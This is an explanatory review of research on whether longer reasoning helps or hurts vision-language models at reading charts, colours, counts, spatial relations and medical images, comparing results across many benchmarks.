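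To find out why performance declined, Liu and colleagues classified errors in the reasoning traces of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. When the model could think for longer, it missed fewer details of the chart. But it also repeated itself more and described more elements that weren't there, and some of these hallucinations ended up in its code. Li and colleagues suggested a similar problem in ChartAnchor, but they attributed it to thinking itself rather than to too much thinking. Liu and colleagues didn't separate invented colours or values from invented panels or labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether long reasoning damages some properties more than others.

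These models also need a high token limit. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the same Qwen model used an average of about 6,500 reasoning tokens to edit a ChartEdit chart and 9,600 to redraw a ChartMimic one. Many of these reasoning chains would exceed ChartAnchor's limit of 4,096 tokens, if that limit includes reasoning.

### Charts, web pages and printed text

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares four large models at two settings each. The comparisons are not equally clean, because Alibaba trained the two Qwen versions separately, and Gemini and GPT-5 could still reason a little at their lower settings. Only Claude Opus 4.1 was tested with its thinking mode simply on or off. The table gives the lower setting first. Design2Code tests how well a model turns a picture of a web page into code, and OCRBench tests text recognition on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

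| Model | Settings | ChartMimic | Design2Code | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Non-thinking → thinking version | 80.5 → 78.4 | 92.0 → 93.4 | 920 → 875 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking budget of 128 → full thinking | 79.9 → 83.9 | 90.3 → 89.2 | 872 → 866 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal → high effort | 41.4 → 62.1 | 88.9 → 92.5 | 787 → 810 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Off → on | 82.9 → 85.2 | 85.3 → 88.5 | 750 → 764 |

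More thinking raised the score in eight of the twelve comparisons. Only Qwen3-VL-235B improved on web pages but got worse at text recognition, as would be expected if more thinking reliably helped structure and harmed fine reading. GPT-5 and Claude improved on both, and Gemini did slightly worse on both.

GPT-5's 20.7-point gain on ChartMimic is hard to interpret. The older GPT-4o scored above 80 on it in Liu and colleagues' tests, so GPT-5's 41.4 at minimal effort probably reflects failed programs or badly formatted answers more than an inability to see the chart. The Qwen team doesn't report how many programs ran.

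Qwen's loss on text recognition is more consistent. The thinking version scored 40 to 77 points lower on OCRBench at all six sizes. Since Claude and GPT-5 improved with more thinking, the loss may come from how Alibaba trained the thinking versions rather than from reasoning in general.

CharXiv's descriptive questions mostly require finding and reading what is on a chart, while its reasoning questions require several steps. At every Qwen3-VL size, the thinking version gained more on reasoning questions (2.4 to 10.6 points) than on descriptive ones. Descriptive scores rarely fell, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 7.8. The smallest models gained most on both types of question.

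Even this finding doesn't hold for every model and benchmark. On ChartQA, score changes for the Qwen3-VL pairs ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 7.5, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B lost more than 11 points when Wang and colleagues tested it in thinking mode.

### Colour without a chart

A redrawn chart can have the wrong colours because the model misread them, matched them to the wrong labels or made a mistake in the code. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested colour more directly, with multiple-choice questions about photographs, paintings and generated images. It compared GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Both are older models without the long thinking of current ones, but each was compared with itself.

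Reasoning improved average accuracy on questions about colour by 4.35 percentage points. Some of the changes were:

| Task | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing the numerical code of a single colour | +9.35 |
| Reading numbers hidden in coloured dots | +9.30 |
| Estimating how much of an image a colour covers | +8.60 |
| Comparing colours | +1.50 |
| Naming or detecting a colour | +1.95 |
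| Judging colours in optical illusions | −4.80 |

The gain in naming colours is negligible. The percentages are consistent with a set of 76 questions, on which GPT-4o would have got one more right with reasoning and Gemini two more. Liang and colleagues show examples in which a model misidentifies a colour at the start and further steps don't correct it. A model that answers directly would presumably give the same wrong colour, so these examples are not evidence that reasoning makes the error worse.

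The first task in the table is the closest to chart-to-code, because a program that draws a chart has to specify colours, often as numerical codes. Liang and colleagues found that most models couldn't produce these codes directly and needed intermediate steps to reach a reasonable answer. If that carries over to charts, thinking should help a model turn a colour it sees into the right colour code. But charts are harder, because the colour may fill only a thin line instead of the whole image.

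Optical illusions were the exception. Liang and colleagues found that longer reasoning drew the models' attention to the misleading surroundings and away from the colours they had to compare. Most of the 32 models in the benchmark did better on these questions with greyscale versions of the images. An ordinary chart legend isn't designed to mislead in this way, so the result is weak evidence that thinking would make models worse at reading chart colours.

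Reasoning also made answers more stable when the colours of an image changed but the correct answer didn't. GPT-4o answered the original and all its recoloured versions correctly for 46.2% of images without reasoning and 69.9% with it. Gemini improved by only 2.9 points.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

The claim that thinking harms colour has the least support. Chart2Code has 12 paired comparisons with rule-based scores, including those on tasks with new data. Colour scores rose with thinking on in nine of them and never fell by more than 2.7 points. ColorBench found a similar pattern outside charts, except on illusions.

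It is more plausible that thinking helps layout, colour and data by different amounts. The average gain across those 12 comparisons was 6.5 points for layout, 3.5 for data and 1.8 for colour. Layout gained the most, as ChartAnchor's claim would suggest, but this order isn't stable. Layout fell in every editing pair, and the averages combine only three models and include the comparisons that selection may have distorted.

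The evidence on data is too mixed to show that thinking either harms or consistently helps. The rule-based score credits bar positions and widths as well as heights, and the tasks with new data supply the values in a table. A clean test would run one model with thinking on and off, keep only the charts where both programs ran, and score the values the model read from the image separately from everything else.

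## Why would written reasoning help with structure more than with exact values?

One explanation is that structure is easier to put into words. A model that writes "two rows of three panels" has described almost all of a figure's layout, and can reason as well from that sentence as from the image. But a sentence such as "the green line rises to about 50" leaves out the shade and the exact height, which the model can't recover by reasoning from the sentence.

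This would explain why layout gained more than colour in Chart2Code's tasks with new data. Tests on other images only partly support this explanation, and some suggest that the difficulty arises before reasoning begins.

### What a sentence keeps

Reasoning can make up for an inaccurate first reading of a figure's layout, partly because layout is discrete. The number of rows is a whole number, so misjudging the edge of a panel by ten pixels doesn't change it. Layout is also redundant, because each panel has its own axes and often its own title. Panels usually form a regular grid too, so a model that finds six panels and sees three in the top row can infer that the other three form a second row.

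A bar can be any height, and usually no rule connects its height to that of the next one. A bar at 47 looks much like a bar at 48, and both are plausible sales figures. Some charts do have such a rule. The slices of a pie chart, for example, have to add up to 100%. If the explanation is right, thinking should help with data in those cases too.

Structure also has far fewer possible answers than exact values do. A grid of up to four rows and four columns can have only 16 layouts. Twenty bars, each read to the nearest unit on an axis from 0 to 60, can have 61²⁰ combinations of values, or about 5 × 10³⁵.

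Information theory gives a precise version of the claim that lost detail stays lost. Let Z be the true height of a bar, D the model's written description and A its answer. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the model works out its answer from the description alone, then

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; D)

If the model answers from its description, D, alone, the answer can't contain more information about the height, Z, than the description does. But the visual tokens, V, remain in the model's input while it reasons. If the model also uses them, the limit becomes I(Z; D, V), which may be much higher. The explanation therefore also has to assume that models rarely go back to the image or gain little when they do.

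Text can express exact values, such as "47.3" or the six-character code for a colour, and the program that draws a chart is a complete written description of it. The hard part is getting the right number from the image into the text.

### Twenty values at once

Exact answers are also harder for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model reads each value in a chart acceptably 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. For a chart with 20 values, the chance that all of them are right is

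0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A layout that depends on only two facts, the number of rows and the number of columns, would be right 90% of the time at the same accuracy per fact. The model would seem much better at layout even though it read every fact equally well.

All-or-nothing scoring can also exaggerate or hide the effect of thinking. For charts with 20 independent readings each, if thinking raised the accuracy of each reading from 95% to 97%, the share of fully correct charts would rise from 36% to 54%. If it raised a weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, the share would stay close to zero despite the improvement.

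This arithmetic doesn't explain low scores on tests that give partial credit, because a model that gets 19 of 20 values right still has an F1 of 0.95. The arithmetic matters more for ChartAnchor's table task, where one wrong value makes the whole row count as wrong, and most for tests that accept only a completely correct answer.

### Counting coloured blocks

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, has both kinds of question about the same objects. Most of its 13 tasks show two views, from opposite sides, of an object made of 10 to 15 connected blocks. Some tasks require a single judgment, such as how many different colours the object has, while others require a complete answer, such as the number of blocks of every colour. Software generates the objects, so the correct answers are known exactly.

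BedBench tested 12 open-weight models with and without thinking, and four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only with thinking. Thirty volunteers also answered one question from each task.

The table shows the open models' average accuracy on seven of the tasks, with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Rounding explains differences of 0.1.

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking | Change in points |
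|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the different colours | 27.1% | 41.0% | +13.9 |
| Judging whether the object fits in a container | 58.8% | 72.6% | +13.8 |
| Judging whether any column exceeds a given height | 70.2% | 72.9% | +2.8 |
| Giving the exact number of blocks of every colour | 0.7% | 1.0% | +0.3 |
| Naming the most common colour or colours | 14.0% | 13.6% | −0.4 |
| Counting the visible floors | 55.8% | 48.4% | −7.4 |
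| Counting all the blocks | 29.2% | 20.2% | −8.9 |

The two large gains fit the explanation well. A model can list the colours it has found and check each new one against the list, and it can write down an object's three dimensions and compare them with the container's. But one of these gains was on a question about colour, so BedBench doesn't support the idea that thinking helps with structure and not with colour. For that question, the models had to recognise which of 12 colours were present, which is much easier than matching an exact shade.

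The number of floors is a problem for this explanation. It is a small whole number, as easy to state as the number of panels in a figure, yet accuracy fell with thinking. An answer that is easy to put into words is evidently not enough for thinking to help. BedBench suggests that the intermediate steps also have to be easy to write out, as with a list of colours. This is plausible, but the paper identified such steps by looking at traces from tasks where thinking had helped. Counting blocks floor by floor would also be easy to write out, yet thinking made the total less accurate.

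Another weakness of the comparison is that the team used different prompts for the two modes. The thinking-mode prompt broke each task into steps, while the prompt for direct answering was short. The changes in the table therefore combine the effects of thinking and of the prompt.

This affects the most striking result, from an experiment with larger thinking budgets. Its figures are averages for two of the strongest open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B.

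| Task | No thinking | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the different colours | 49.0% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Counting all the blocks | 37.4% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Spotting a false two-dimensional view | 51.5% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 45.8% |

Accuracy in counting all the blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8%, but almost all of the drop came with the switch to thinking mode, when the prompt also changed. Quadrupling the thinking budget after that made little difference. More thinking didn't restore accuracy, but the experiment is weak evidence that longer thinking reduced it. On the third task, accuracy did fall by a further 3.7 points between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

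### Why the exact counts fail

The volunteers gave the exact number of blocks of every colour in 28 of 30 cases (93.3%). The best model, Gemma4-31B with thinking, did so in 7.2% of cases, and the four frontier models in between 1% and 6%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

All-or-nothing scoring is only part of the reason. Without thinking, the open models counted the blocks correctly for just 32.5% of the colours in an object. When BedBench asked about one colour at a time, the figure was 33.2%, so the length of the answer was not the main problem either. Errors also tended to occur together. If they had been independent, the models would have got every count right for only 0.07% of objects, a tenth of the actual share.

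The exact score may miss a slight benefit from thinking. With thinking on, the average error per colour fell from 0.80 blocks to 0.74. A program that ignored the image and always gave each colour's average count would still do better, with an error of 0.69.

Much of the difficulty comes from the three-dimensional views. When BedBench redrew each object's blocks as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score for complete answers rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Ordinary charts are also flat and usually show each mark separately, so BedBench's scores near 1% probably exaggerate how badly the same models would do on charts.

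The tiles also show how errors on individual colours reduce the chance of a fully correct answer. Qwen3.5-27B counted 91.0% of the colours correctly, and an object had 7.7 colours on average. If the errors were independent, about 49% of its answers would be fully correct, close to the 52.4% observed. In most of the wrong answers, the only error was that the model reported a gold block as yellow. In a chart, confusing two similar colours could mean assigning a line to the wrong company.

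To see how errors arose during thinking, the BedBench team annotated 65 reasoning traces by hand, one per task from each of five models. The best open model varied by task, so seven models appear in the set. Of the 44 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the image. Correct observations appeared in 16 of the 21 traces that ended in a correct answer, but in only three of the 44 that did not. The open models often repeated earlier steps instead of looking at the image again, and many ran out of tokens.

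These figures fit the idea that reasoning builds on a faulty first reading, but they don't show that reasoning caused the misreading. Some traces with serious misreadings still ended in the right answer. For GPT-5 and the two Gemini models, the team had only summaries of the reasoning, taken from the companies' chat interfaces.

### The counts reach the language model

A model might miscount because the image encoder lost the information or because the language model failed to use it. To investigate this, the BedBench team trained a probe, a small network that predicts something from another model's internal vectors. The probe predicted the number of blocks of each colour from the visual tokens that Qwen3.5-27B's connector passes to the language model, 169 for each of the two views. The team trained it on 800 generated objects and tested it on the benchmark's 100 objects.

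The probe got every count right for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for Qwen3.5-27B when it answered directly. So enough information to answer most of the questions had reached the language model, which is evidence against the view that the encoder alone is at fault.

The gap between 65.0% and 3.0% overstates the language model's weakness, because the probe had 800 training examples for this exact task and the language model had none. In a fairer comparison, the team trained the language model on the same 800 objects and left the encoder and connector unchanged. Its score rose to 68.6%, about the same as the probe's. The visual tokens were already good enough, but before this training the language model had not learned to extract the counts from them.

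Written reasoning didn't cause this failure, since Qwen3.5-27B did almost as badly when it answered directly (3.0%) as when it thought first (1.4%). The idea that a written description drops exact values is therefore incomplete, because the model could fail to recover them without writing one.

The model used its counts very well once it had them as text. The team asked the trained model which colours were most common, a question its own counts were enough to answer. It was right 35.0% of the time when it answered from the images and 74.2% when it was given its own counts as text. For objects whose counts were all correct, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. Wang and colleagues' test with values extracted from charts gave a similar result.

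The probe is limited as evidence about charts because its blocks are large and fairly distinct, with a palette of 12 colours. The encoder preserves the number of blocks, but it may still lose a slight difference in shade or the difference between bars at 50 and 51.

### Does reasoning in text displace vision?

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that the loss happens earlier, when current models turn the image into vectors suited to language before they begin to reason. They say this step loses details that are hard to describe, and further reasoning in text can't recover them. They predict that object categories and coarse spatial layout survive, while geometric relations and pixel-level detail do not. This is close to the pattern Li and colleagues reported in ChartAnchor.

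Their mathematical argument divides the loss into two parts. The encoder may fail to capture what the task needs, an error they call ε_enc. Converting the encoder's output into a form that the language model can use may lose more, which they call ε_proj. If small changes in what the model sees cause only proportionally small changes in its answer, then

error in the answer ≤ L × (ε_enc + ε_proj)

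where L is a constant that depends on the task. This gives a ceiling on the error. To show that some error is unavoidable, Gao and colleagues need two images with different correct answers to end up as the same vectors. They argue that this happens because the conversion moves images with similar meanings but different geometry much closer together.

Shrinking the differences in a detail can make it hard to use without destroying it. Suppose one number represents the type of chart and another the height of a bar, and the conversion divides the second by 1,000. Differences in height become tiny, but multiplying by 1,000 recovers them exactly, unless they have been lost to noise or rounding. BedBench's probe suggests that something like this can happen with counts.

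Gao and colleagues also built a test, the Turing Eye Test, from images that are easy to check by eye but hard to describe. The images include words hidden in scenes, distorted three-dimensional characters, numbers made of coloured dots and fused Chinese characters. Fifteen models scored almost zero, even with 32 attempts per image. The researchers then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the four tasks. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt.

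| Part trained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Connector | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

In BedBench, training the language model alone was enough. Here it barely helped, while training the encoder helped a great deal. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. An encoder may preserve the number of coloured blocks and still miss a word hidden in the texture of a scene. These results don't show which part limits chart reading, and that may differ between colours and bar heights.

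The Turing Eye Test is better evidence that reasoning fails to repair poor perception than that it displaces good perception. Kimi-VL and its thinking version both scored zero on the first attempt at all four tasks, so thinking could not have lowered the score. Reasoning can help with such images, as it did when models in ColorBench had to read numbers hidden in coloured dots.

Gao and colleagues found that lowering the resolution of the images raised accuracy on the hidden words, even though it removes detail. This complicates the idea that the encoder loses fine detail. They conclude that the models rely on coarse meaning. The result also suggests that the models had been picking up the detailed scene and missing the larger shape of the word.

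Gao and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that need fine spatial information, such as geometry, precise counting and judging what lies behind an object. They accept that reasoning in text works well for many other questions about images. They also report that the effects of training the encoder didn't carry over to tasks in a different visual style, so the training showed where a weakness was but didn't fix it.

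### Describing a face

People can also do worse after putting what they see into words. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face were less likely to recognise it later than people who didn't. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. It also occurs with other things that are hard to describe, but not with things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

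In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in vision-language models. They showed each model a generated face and asked it to find the same person among five others. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so an ordinary verbal description couldn't identify the right one. The table compares direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning on 500 such problems. Guessing would get 20% right.

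| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse with reasoning, although chance could explain the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B. The two InternVL2 models scored below the level of guessing even without reasoning, often because they said all the pictures showed the same person. The other four could do the task to some extent without reasoning, so their lower scores are more direct evidence that reasoning does harm than the Turing Eye Test provides.

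Liu and colleagues don't claim that models and people think alike, and the parallel between them failed on one of the study's visual tasks. People judge how water will behave in a tilted cup more accurately when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Reasoning made no significant difference to any of the five models tested on that task, with changes from −8 to +2 points on 100 problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words doesn't replace a more useful approach.

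A person choosing between faces has to remember the first one, and describing it may interfere with that memory, whereas the model has both the first face and the candidates in its input throughout. If reasoning makes the model choose badly, the model must be giving too much weight to the words or too little to the image.

The faces are also an extreme case. Liu and colleagues made sure that the most obvious description would be useless, whereas a chart's colours and values can be named exactly with codes and numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small loss also shows that a model can reason during such a task and still perceive well. The models are from 2024 and were prompted to reason instead of using a trained thinking mode, so the size of the effect may be different today.

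### Comparing bars without reading them

Some chart questions are easier to answer by looking than by writing down values. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes textual reasoning, which works from printed text or values already extracted, from visual reasoning, which works from the marks themselves. Judging by eye whether two variables in a scatter plot are closely related is visual reasoning, and it is much quicker than estimating the position of every point and calculating a correlation.

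Researchers wrote the ChartMuseum benchmark's 1,162 questions about 928 real charts. To check how much the questions depend on seeing the chart, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out the text printed on each one, then answer from that text alone. On the older ChartQA benchmark, it scored 74.1% from the text and 87.4% from the image. On ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% from the text and 61.3% from the image. Most ChartMuseum questions therefore need information that isn't in the chart's printed text.

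If thinking mainly helps with what is easy to put into words, it should help more on textual questions than on visual ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores with and without extended thinking, its long reasoning mode, do not show this pattern.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Standard mode | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly visual | 510 | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| Both visual and textual reasoning needed | 133 | 55.6% | 56.4% |
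| Either kind sufficient | 234 | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| Textual | 123 | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 60.3% | 61.7% |

Accuracy rose slightly on visual questions and fell slightly on textual ones, the opposite of the prediction. These changes are too small to support much of a conclusion, since the fall on textual questions was only three answers. Both modes also received a step-by-step prompt, so the test compared more written reasoning with less. The clearest finding is that the large accuracy gap between visual and textual questions remained in both modes.

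The scores date from May 2025, and models have improved at chart questions since then. On the separate CharXiv benchmark, Mercor, a company that publishes its own leaderboards, lists four newer models at 92.1% to 94.6%. The same models score about 83% on Mercor's extension of that benchmark. These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning and how much from better perception.

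Writing can make a visual question harder by replacing a comparison with two harder measurements, as the mistakes in ChartMuseum show. In an illustrative case, two bars stand side by side at 47 and 48, and the question is which is taller. A person can compare their tops directly, but a model that first writes down a value for each bar has to get both nearly right. If its readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, it will put the bars in the wrong order about 32% of the time.

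Tang and colleagues define a strategy error as one in which a model doesn't see how to answer a question visually and either uses a less direct method, often estimating values, or gives up. They examined 50 wrong answers from each of two models, excluding purely textual questions, and found strategy errors in 16% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini misread values more often than Claude did, in 14 cases, and in three of these it had estimated values for a question it could have answered by comparing sizes. In most of the wrong answers from both models, however, the model failed at a visual step the question required, such as matching a line to its legend or comparing two areas.

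## On which visual tasks does step-by-step reasoning lower accuracy?

Outside charts, step-by-step reasoning most clearly lowers accuracy in finding objects, counting them and judging where they are, skills also needed to read the marks on a chart. Written reasoning usually helps with mathematics, science and comparing several images. However, most of this evidence comes from prompting older models, and one model trained to reason did better at counting, a task on which prompting had lowered accuracy.

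### Twelve kinds of task

Jin and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, testing 14 general models and eight reasoning-trained ones on 12 kinds of task. For 13 of the general models, they compared direct answers with answers given after a prompt to think first.

| Task | Questions | Average change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 200 | −4.8% |
| Locating a described object | 300 | −4.6% |
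| Questions that need outside knowledge | 200 | −3.3% |
| Algorithmic puzzles | 200 | +0.2% |
| Mixed general tests | 600 | +0.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 200 | +0.6% |
| Reading text in images | 400 | +0.8% |
| Hallucination tests | 500 | +1.1% |
| Logical puzzles | 200 | +1.9% |
| Science | 200 | +2.9% |
| Comparing several images | 200 | +4.9% |
| Mathematics | 200 | +6.1% |

Changes of about 1% mean little here. Each model answered each question once, and if reasoning changed whether a model was right on 40 of 200 questions, the standard error for that model would be about 3 points. Averaging over 13 models reduces the error, but by less than if they had answered different questions. The losses in counting and locating are more convincing. The small rise in accuracy on hallucination tests does not support ChartAnchor's suggestion that reasoning amplifies hallucinations, at least for prompted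 reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning can make a count wrong when the model counts from a list that omits some objects. In one published example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "9" when asked directly how many items were in a computer-generated scene. When it reasoned, it listed the objects one by one, left out two and answered "7". Listing did help models count the distinct colours in BedBench, where a model could mention the same colour twice without affecting the total.

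In the object-location task, a model gives the coordinates of a box around whatever a phrase such as "pink shirt" describes. Some of the drop in accuracy with reasoning may come from formatting, because the prompt didn't specify whether to give two corners or one corner and a size. In the published example, InternVL3-38B gave four unlabelled numbers when it answered directly and two named corners when it reasoned. If the scoring software read both answers the same way, it could have marked a good box as wrong.

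The loss of accuracy on knowledge questions doesn't fit a purely perceptual explanation. One such question asks for a famous man associated with the sport in a picture, which requires little fine visual detail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning steps are unnecessary for such tasks and may distract the model.

Step-by-step reasoning helped models compare several images because they tended to describe each image in turn and then reason from the descriptions, which let them combine information from all the images. On logical and algorithmic puzzles, reasoning tended to improve accuracy for larger models, while smaller ones often gained nothing or became less accurate.

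### Gains after reasoning training

Training a model to think can improve its performance on tasks where prompting it to think makes it worse. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking scored 8.5% higher than the ordinary Gemini-2.0-Flash on counting and 10.5% higher on knowledge questions, two of the three tasks that prompting had made worse. It also scored 18.0% higher in mathematics and 24.7% higher on algorithmic puzzles.

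The thinking version of Google's model lost 1.3% on locating objects, 2.0% on reading text and 8.3% on spatial reasoning. These figures don't isolate the effect of thinking, because Google may have changed more than the length of the reasoning. But the gain in counting shows that a model can reason at length and still count better than its predecessor. The five open reasoning models in the study improved little or not at all on average, so the benefit depends on the training.

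### Seeing the image and reasoning about it

To find out which step was failing, Jin and colleagues split problems into smaller questions, which they call probes. For one geometry problem, the visual probe was to identify how two triangles in the diagram were related (they were similar). The textual probe was to solve the resulting equation, (12 − 8)/y = y/8, for y. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes and GPT-4.1 filtered them. People then checked 400 and judged 93.0% of the mathematical probes and 88.5% of the logical ones accurate.

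Models scored about 20% lower on visual probes than on textual ones. Across models, scores on the full problems also correlated more strongly with scores on visual probes (0.84 in mathematics and 0.88 in logical puzzles) than with scores on textual ones (0.70 and 0.79). With at most 22 models, these differences in correlation are too small to show that visual skill matters more. The gap of about 20% is better evidence that the visual steps were harder.

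Jin and colleagues also classified the models' mistakes by hand. They attributed over 80% of those on logical puzzles to visual reasoning, which they define as reading the image correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They would count a misread colour or number as a perception error. Their results therefore don't show that most failures on these puzzles begin with a misreading, which is what Li and colleagues suggested for charts.

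Jin and colleagues also measured how often models reconsider the image (visual reflection) and how often they reconsider their argument (verbal reflection). They divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where each kind of reflection occurred. In reasoning-trained models, verbal reflection rose to a peak around the middle of the trace, while visual reflection declined throughout.

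This decline may not be a fault, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to count ordinary descriptions, such as a remark that a red circle seems to be next to a box, as visual reflection too. A model that described a diagram accurately and then did the algebra would therefore show the same decline.

Frequent rechecking doesn't guarantee success either. Tan and colleagues examined traces in which small models with thinking modes never answered a geometry problem. The models repeatedly rechecked crowded labels, faint grid ticks and small right-angle markers without reading them any more clearly. Unfinished traces were also more common when the whole problem appeared in the image than when most of it was in text.

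In another test, Jin and colleagues covered essential parts of mathematical images with mosaics. Reasoning models produced more reflection of both kinds but still usually answered. OpenAI's o3, which can crop and zoom, did better in one published example. It enlarged the covered areas of a pentagon, detected that two angles were hidden and prompted the user for them.

### Where things are

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning. Seven sets mostly concern relations within a single image, such as which object is to the left of another. The other six involve depth, several viewpoints or movement.

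The seven open models without reasoning training scored an average of 2.5 points lower when prompted to think first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Its largest drop was from 83.8% to 76.1%, on CV-Bench questions about depth and distance.

Some of the average loss may come from missing answers rather than spatial mistakes. InternVL3.5-38B lost 4.5 points, the most of the seven models, and more than half of that loss came from two benchmarks. Its accuracy on one of them, MMSI-Bench, fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Most of the Qwen-based models scored around 25% there without seeing any images, so a score of 12.7% suggests that many responses contained no answer the scoring model could identify.

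Eight of the models were reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the effect of the prompt can be separated from that of training. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Vision-G1 | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| ThinkLite | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| GThinker | 39.4% | 62.5% |
| TreeVGR | 62.6% | 61.1% |
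| VL-Rethinker | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| ViGoRL | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| Vision-R1 | 59.6% | 58.9% |
| R1-Onevision | 47.8% | 46.9% |

Kancheti and colleagues emphasise that seven of the eight trained models scored lower when reasoning than the original model did with an ordinary prompt. This is a fair criticism of training meant to improve visual reasoning, although ThinkLite and GThinker fell short by less than 0.2 points.

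However, six of the eight trained models did better than the original model when both reasoned. Reasoning lowered the original model's accuracy by 3.0 points, but lowered the trained models' accuracy by only about 0.9 points on average, excluding GThinker, which often produced malformed output with the ordinary prompt. So training seems to have removed most of the harm that prompting caused, with little gain over direct answering.

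The ordinary prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so the trained models may have done some reasoning with both prompts. This matters most for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model trained to reason at length, which scored 66.1% with the ordinary prompt and 65.4% with the reasoning prompt.

The reasoning prompt barely changed the scores of OpenAI's models. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.5 points and lowered GPT-5's by 0.7, and the other three changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 points. Kancheti and colleagues think these models may have avoided a larger loss of accuracy because their reasoning was short, since GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per answer and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking about 3,600. But GPT-5 models can reason in text that users don't see, so the visible text may be only part of their reasoning.

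To explain these mixed results, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) proposes that reasoning helps or hurts depending largely on whether the spatial relation a model writes down is more accurate than its direct reading of the image.

### Describing a blank image

Kancheti and colleagues also tested whether reasoning leads models to invent visual details. They replaced every image with a plain grey one of the same size and asked the same questions. Guessing would score 38.8% on average. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6%, but seven of the eight reasoning-trained models scored between 41% and 45%. These models could evidently work out some answers from the wording of the questions and general knowledge.

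A second version of the test, No-Image++, added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the correct answer. The original model chose it 76.4% of the time with the ordinary prompt, but only 43.4% of the time with the reasoning prompt. The prompts differed only in an added instruction to write out the thinking before the answer, so this is fairly clean evidence that asking a model to reason can make it less likely to report that it can't see something.

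Reasoning training made the problem worse in most cases. The eight trained models chose the correct option 21.9% of the time on average, ranging from 5.6% for GThinker to 47.7% for VL-Rethinker. In one example, ViGoRL was given a blank image and asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance appeared to be at the bottom, with the trees higher up, and gave coordinates. Caves are usually below trees, so the answer probably came from a language prior.

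Some prompts encouraged guessing. ViGoRL's own prompt instructed it to pick the most relevant option if the correct answer was unclear. The usual prompt for OmniSpatial, one of the 13 benchmarks, instructed models never to refuse or say that they lacked information. Low scores may therefore result partly from following these instructions, though this matters less when comparing the original model's two scores.

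GThinker's accuracy was 62.5% with the real images and 44.2% with grey ones, so it was clearly using the images. The test therefore doesn't show that reasoning models ignore images when they have them. No-Image++ does show that a fluent description in a trace is not evidence that the model saw what it describes.

### Medical images

Medical images are hard to perceive accurately because the important details are often subtle and unfamiliar. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with prompted reasoning for seven models on five medical benchmarks. Direct answering was more accurate in 34 of the 35 comparisons. The average loss from reasoning ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 points for Hulu-Med-7B, a model specialised in medicine. Gemini-3-Flash lost 5.1 points.

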